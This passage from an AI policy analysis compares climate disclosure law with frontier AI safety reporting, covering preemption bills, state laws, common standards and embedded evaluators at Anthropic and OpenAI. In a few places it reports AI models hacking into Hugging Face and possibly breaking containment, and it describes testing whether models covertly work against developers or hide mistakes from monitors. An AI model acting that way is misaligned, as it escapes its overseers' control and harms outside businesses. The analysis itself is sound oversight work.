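The department does not appear to have challenged any of the three frontier safety laws. They may be less attractive targets because some leading developers support such laws and Trump's own September accord with AI companies includes audits and internal controls. Those reasons are political, though, and the administration could change its mind. In November the department also created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). That group has a different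 purpose from the one set up to challenge state laws.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also require leading developers to disclose risks. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft excludes most companies that only use AI.

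SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all regulate the development of AI models, so the draft bill's three-year freeze on state laws would probably suspend most of their requirements. The bill's audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois, so it could make oversight stricter in some respects even as it suspended state rules. But a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

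The draft was one of many proposals. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, for instance, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on disclosing training data. Federal disclosure rules would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, so Congress can't avoid First Amendment challenges by replacing state laws with its own.

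The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure for federal rules. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, calling for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. The Great American AI Act was still a draft then, in late July.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A Democratic Congress may demand stricter duties in return for overriding state laws, and Trump could veto the result.

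### One national rule or several state laws?

The administration argues for a national rule on the grounds that companies should not have to follow "50 discordant" state laws. A single federal office could replace the separate state incident reports with one report, compare incidents across the country, and use classified intelligence that a state may not be able to see. It could also hire specialists whom three state offices would otherwise compete for.

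In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Congress could do this without overriding state law by setting minimum duties and letting states add to them.

The complaint that state laws are inconsistent is currently weak for frontier safety, because one framework can satisfy all three states. It would be stronger if more states passed laws with different thresholds or required developers to run conflicting tests.

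The best reason to keep the state laws is that they already exist, while Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement. Three years is also a long time to suspend them. California took less time to go from the veto of SB 1047 to its lawsuit against OpenAI. If Congress suspended the state laws and the federal replacement had gaps, states could not fill those gaps until the suspension ended.

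State laws also provide some protection against changes in federal policy. After the SEC stopped defending its climate rule, California could still require large companies to report their emissions. If federal law had displaced California's, those companies might not have had to report them. The same could happen with AI safety reporting if Congress overrode the state laws and a later administration declined to enforce the federal rule.

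A federal law with enforceable duties and regular audits could be better than the three state laws, especially if it covered powerful models below their computing threshold. Freezing the state laws would be worse than leaving them alone if the federal duties were weak or the freeze began before the federal system was working. New York is meanwhile preparing to enforce its own rules. Its attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit in November to enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

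## Where does the comparison between climate reporting and AI safety reporting hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds well for the politics of disclosure. In both fields, companies published voluntary documents, lawmakers then made reporting mandatory, and critics soon argued about whether the requirements went too far or not far enough. The comparison fails mainly on measurement. A company can calculate its emissions from its fuel bills, but an AI company has no similar way to calculate the chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon. Several other differences follow from this one.

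### Seven points of comparison

| | Climate reporting | AI safety reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What companies measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gas, plus judgments about financial risk | Test scores, plus judgments about catastrophic risk |
| Who uses the reports | Investors, lenders and competitors | Regulators, safety researchers and watchdog groups |
| How many companies report | About 2,000 under SB 253, and 5,000 to 10,000 under the CSRD | A handful under the state laws |
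| Who writes the standard | The ISSB, EFRAG and the GHG Protocol | Mostly each developer |
| Who checks | Accountants and other professional verifiers | Evaluators that the developer invites, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| What follows from a breach | Up to $500,000 a year under SB 253 | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, or 3% of turnover in the EU |
| How fast the subject changes | Slowly | Within months |

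A factory that burns 10,000 megawatt-hours of natural gas can multiply that amount by a standard factor of about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and report roughly 2,000 tonnes. Two accountants with the same gas bills should agree. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. They disagreed about what the evidence justified, which could not be settled by a meter reading like the factory's.

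People can still dispute whether a company has crossed a numerical threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI progress at twice its earlier rate. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that it had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a factory were 1.5% below an emissions limit, a verifier could check its gas meter.

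Climate reports contain judgments too. A company that describes how its strategy would perform under 2 °C of warming is making predictions, and few companies disclosed this voluntarily. Safety frameworks and risk assessments therefore resemble the part of climate reporting with the weakest record.

Climate reports also have readers with money at stake. A bank that lends to a cement maker can use the company's emissions to estimate what a carbon tax would cost the company, and charge it more interest. The Midas Project, which complained about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, could only go to the press and the Attorney General. Some investors care about an AI developer's safety record, but a risk assessment gives them little they can use to price an investment.

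The small number of AI developers makes close oversight easier but comparisons less useful. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* names five companies that SB 53 will cover in practice: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A regulator could examine five companies in much more depth than 2,000. But American factories cut their emissions most when they ranked badly against others in the same industry and state. A developer that ranks fourth out of five can more easily blame the difference on how each company tests its models. Researchers will also struggle to measure SB 53's effect, because they have no large group of similar developers outside the law for comparison.

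Climate reporting breaches and AI safety breaches differ in whether a company can undo them. A furniture maker that understates its emissions by 1,000 tonnes can publish a corrected figure the next year, but a developer that skips a test and lets the public download a dangerous model cannot get the copies back. A fine may deter other developers, but it would not recover those copies.

The TCFD's eleven disclosures stayed the same from 2017 until the FSB disbanded the task force in 2023, while Anthropic redefined a single threshold twice in five months. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models are probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, says the company broadly agrees.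 If that pace holds, each yearly review California conducts of whom SB 53 covers will have to account for as much progress as used to take two years.

### From voluntary text to binding law

New Zealand was probably the first country to pass a law based on the TCFD's recommendations. This excludes the UK's earlier comply-or-explain rule, under which companies could still decline to disclose.

| Voluntary text | Law | Time until enactment | Time until the duty began |
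|---|---|---|---|
| TCFD recommendations, June 2017 | New Zealand's climate disclosure law, October 2021 | 52 months | 67 months |
| TCFD recommendations, June 2017 | California's SB 261, October 2023 | 76 months | Courts have blocked it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | 24 months | 28 months |

AI safety frameworks became law in less than half the time climate disclosure took. The gap is larger within California, where the legislature took 76 months to adopt the TCFD's template for climate reporting and 24 months to adopt AI developers' template for safety frameworks. Lawmakers didn't wait for the voluntary practice to mature. Only about twelve developers had published safety frameworks when California acted, whereas the TCFD had thousands of supporters by 2023.

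The starting dates are partly arbitrary, however. The GHG Protocol published its first corporate standard in 2001, and the UK did not make listed companies report their emissions until 2013, so by those dates climate reporting took about 12 years to become mandatory. The EU's AI Act took effect 11 months after Anthropic published its voluntary policy, but the policy cannot have prompted the Act, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before any AI safety framework existed.

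A short interval is also weak evidence of how much a law demands. SB 53 was easier to pass because it covers few companies and lets them write their own thresholds. New Zealand's standard setter had to decide which scenarios every bank and insurer should use, and companies then needed time to collect data. California could act quickly in part because it left the equivalent decisions to developers.

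### Who could write a common standard?

Governments could build their climate rules on the TCFD's text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on AI too, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and the three state laws. But the consensus is that developers should implement and publish a framework, and it doesn't settle what a good one contains. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Each company chooses its own tests, so a model that crosses one company's threshold might not cross the other's.

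The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, in December 2023. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, so it fits existing assurance practice. But it applies to any organization that develops or uses AI, including a hospital that buys a scheduling tool. It also sets no thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a certified developer could still release a very dangerous model.

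The EU's Code of Practice is much closer to what frontier developers need, but under the AI Act they may rely on it only until the EU has a formal European standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that would write that standard, have concentrated on high-risk systems such as hiring software, and they fell behind schedule even on those. Other governments could copy the Code, though its drafters wrote it to fit one statute and let each developer set its own risk tiers.

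The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and too general for comparing frontier developers. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is a stronger candidate to set a standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards with CAISI's technical help. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a plan in which CAISI itself would define acceptable risk, with help from the White House science office and national security agencies. Either plan would probably need new legislation, and foreign governments may be reluctant to adopt a standard that American security agencies helped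 write.

Like the TCFD, the Frontier Model Forum is a private group that publishes voluntary guidance for companies. But the TCFD's members included investors who read climate reports, and financial regulators commissioned its work. The forum's members are all developers. They know how to test models, so a regulator could reasonably borrow their methods, but it should be more careful about adopting their view of how much risk is acceptable.

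A common standard could start with those methods. The GHG Protocol set rules for counting emissions without limiting how much companies could emit. An AI equivalent could specify which questions a model must answer, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. Two developers could then publish comparable scores even if they disagreed about which score was dangerous. Developers would have to replace the questions regularly, because models improve and old questions can end up in their training data. Measuring emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide takes less upkeep, but replacing questions would still be far easier than agreeing on thresholds.

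### Assessors without a profession

An accountant who audits a company's books usually holds a license that can be revoked, must follow published rules on independence, and has a legal right to the records. AI evaluators mostly work on whatever terms they can negotiate with a developer. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, but ARI says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers today.

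Developers have started to give some independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

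A developer's right to redact can make an assessment hard for outsiders to verify. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White replied for Anthropic that the information could help other AI developers move faster, and declined to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

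Redactions have not always been so extensive. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Evidence about the pace of a company's research may be worth more to competitors than evidence about whether its models misbehave. If so, outside readers will learn least about the risk that AI speeds up its own development, which is also among the hardest risks for them to observe.

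OpenAI followed with a more limited program. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the plans for the other two.

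| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run |
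| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves which staff take part. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

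The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. If its staff find that an unreleased model hides its mistakes from OpenAI's monitors, they can tell the company and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, but not the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The ban therefore covers much of what these assessors are there to find.

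OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors have some protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can report which requests the company refused, and Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since no law required OpenAI to admit anyone.

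Evaluators' independence is harder to fix. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks.

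Funding raises similar questions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent work. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it helps businesses deploy AI and so benefits when customers trust the models. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an assessor. Accountants manage the conflict through licensing and independence rules, but people have barely begun to write such rules for AI evaluation. One early example is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under.

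The climate record suggests that developing the capacity to check reports need not take decades, but that having professionals to do it is not enough. Accountants were ready to check the first CSRD reports, but the EU still had no common standard for how they should do it.

### Is disclosure enough?

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, California's expert group (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the energy industry's history to argue for more than disclosure. The group describes how oil companies studied climate change from the 1960s and found serious risks. ExxonMobil's projections of warming later proved 63% to 83% accurate. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an expert warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The group concludes that outside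 assessment could have given governments better evidence and rewarded more responsible companies.

This history supports access to companies' internal research more than it supports having companies publish safety frameworks. A TCFD report would not have exposed these studies, because it covers how climate change affects the company. The example is weakened by the fact that the companies' findings matched independent academic work, so governments could have acted on public science and mostly did not. The case for outside assessment may be stronger for AI, since any scientist can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission.

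*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on securities law instead. Since 2023, US public companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K within four business days. The paper proposes an equivalent for AI incidents and a yearly report on how each company governs AI. Its survey of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings found that companies wrote almost exclusively about deals and financial results, not risks. The paper also proposes reversing parts of the 2012 JOBS Act that made it easier for very large companies to stay private.

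The Hugging Face break-in shows the proposal's appeal. SB 53 apparently required no report, but under the proposed rule a public company would have had to consider whether a reasonable investor would care that its models had hacked another business. An investor probably would, given the lawsuit that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the paper appeared. Anthropic has since prepared a share prospectus, in which it said in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The risk of investor lawsuits may encourage companies to be that candid.

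But the climate record also shows two limits. The SEC abandoned its climate rule after its leadership changed, and it now says it lacked the authority to issue such extensive rules on a single topic. An AI rule could meet the same objection. Financial materiality also leaves out harm the company doesn't have to pay for. In an AI catastrophe, the damage could far exceed the developer's value. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they have no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that bankrupts the company and one ten times worse.

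In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), Bailey defends transparency as the right place to start. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, also from the institute, Lyons (2026) opposes a stricter alternative, mandatory government vetting of models. Lyons argues that vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition.

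Climate reporting partly supports the case for starting with transparency. It gave companies time to learn and regulators a text to copy. SB 53 has been similarly useful, since the Midas Project could identify OpenAI's missing risk tiers only by comparing published documents. But disclosure doesn't always lead to stronger requirements. The American climate rule never took effect, and Brazil returned to comply or explain before its first mandatory reports were due. Anyone who prefers to begin with disclosure should say what evidence would justify the next step and who would decide.

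According to the Stanford post, disclosure is inadequate for a technology that the law itself calls potentially catastrophic. The post notes that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. (A developer whose framework promises to withhold such a model would still break the law by releasing it.) The post argues that disclosure works only with enforcement and performance standards, and cites the 2008 financial crisis as a case where disclosure failed.

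That claim is too strong in general. American factories cut their emissions after the EPA published their figures, although the program set no emissions limits and the agency had never taken enforcement action under it. A modest average cut across many factories helps because every tonne of carbon dioxide counts equally. The post's conclusion may still be right for AI, because a catastrophe could come from the single most careless developer even if the other four improved, so disclosure would have to work on the developer least inclined to respond to it.

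ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes a similar criticism, that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is fair for the American laws, though the EU's AI Act does require developers to reduce systemic risks. ARI proposes a more detailed alternative in which federal examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but only the government would judge adequacy. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model for 72 hours and would need to ask a court for more time.

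The blueprint also bars the regulator from setting standards that give the public a smaller safety margin than before. This would stop developers from weakening the rules through their own revisions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their voluntary commitments. But Congress could repeal the provision as easily as EU lawmakers cut back the CSRD, and the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The provision also wouldn't solve the measurement problem, because someone would still have to define "adequate" and defend that definition in court before an examiner could reject a framework as inadequate.
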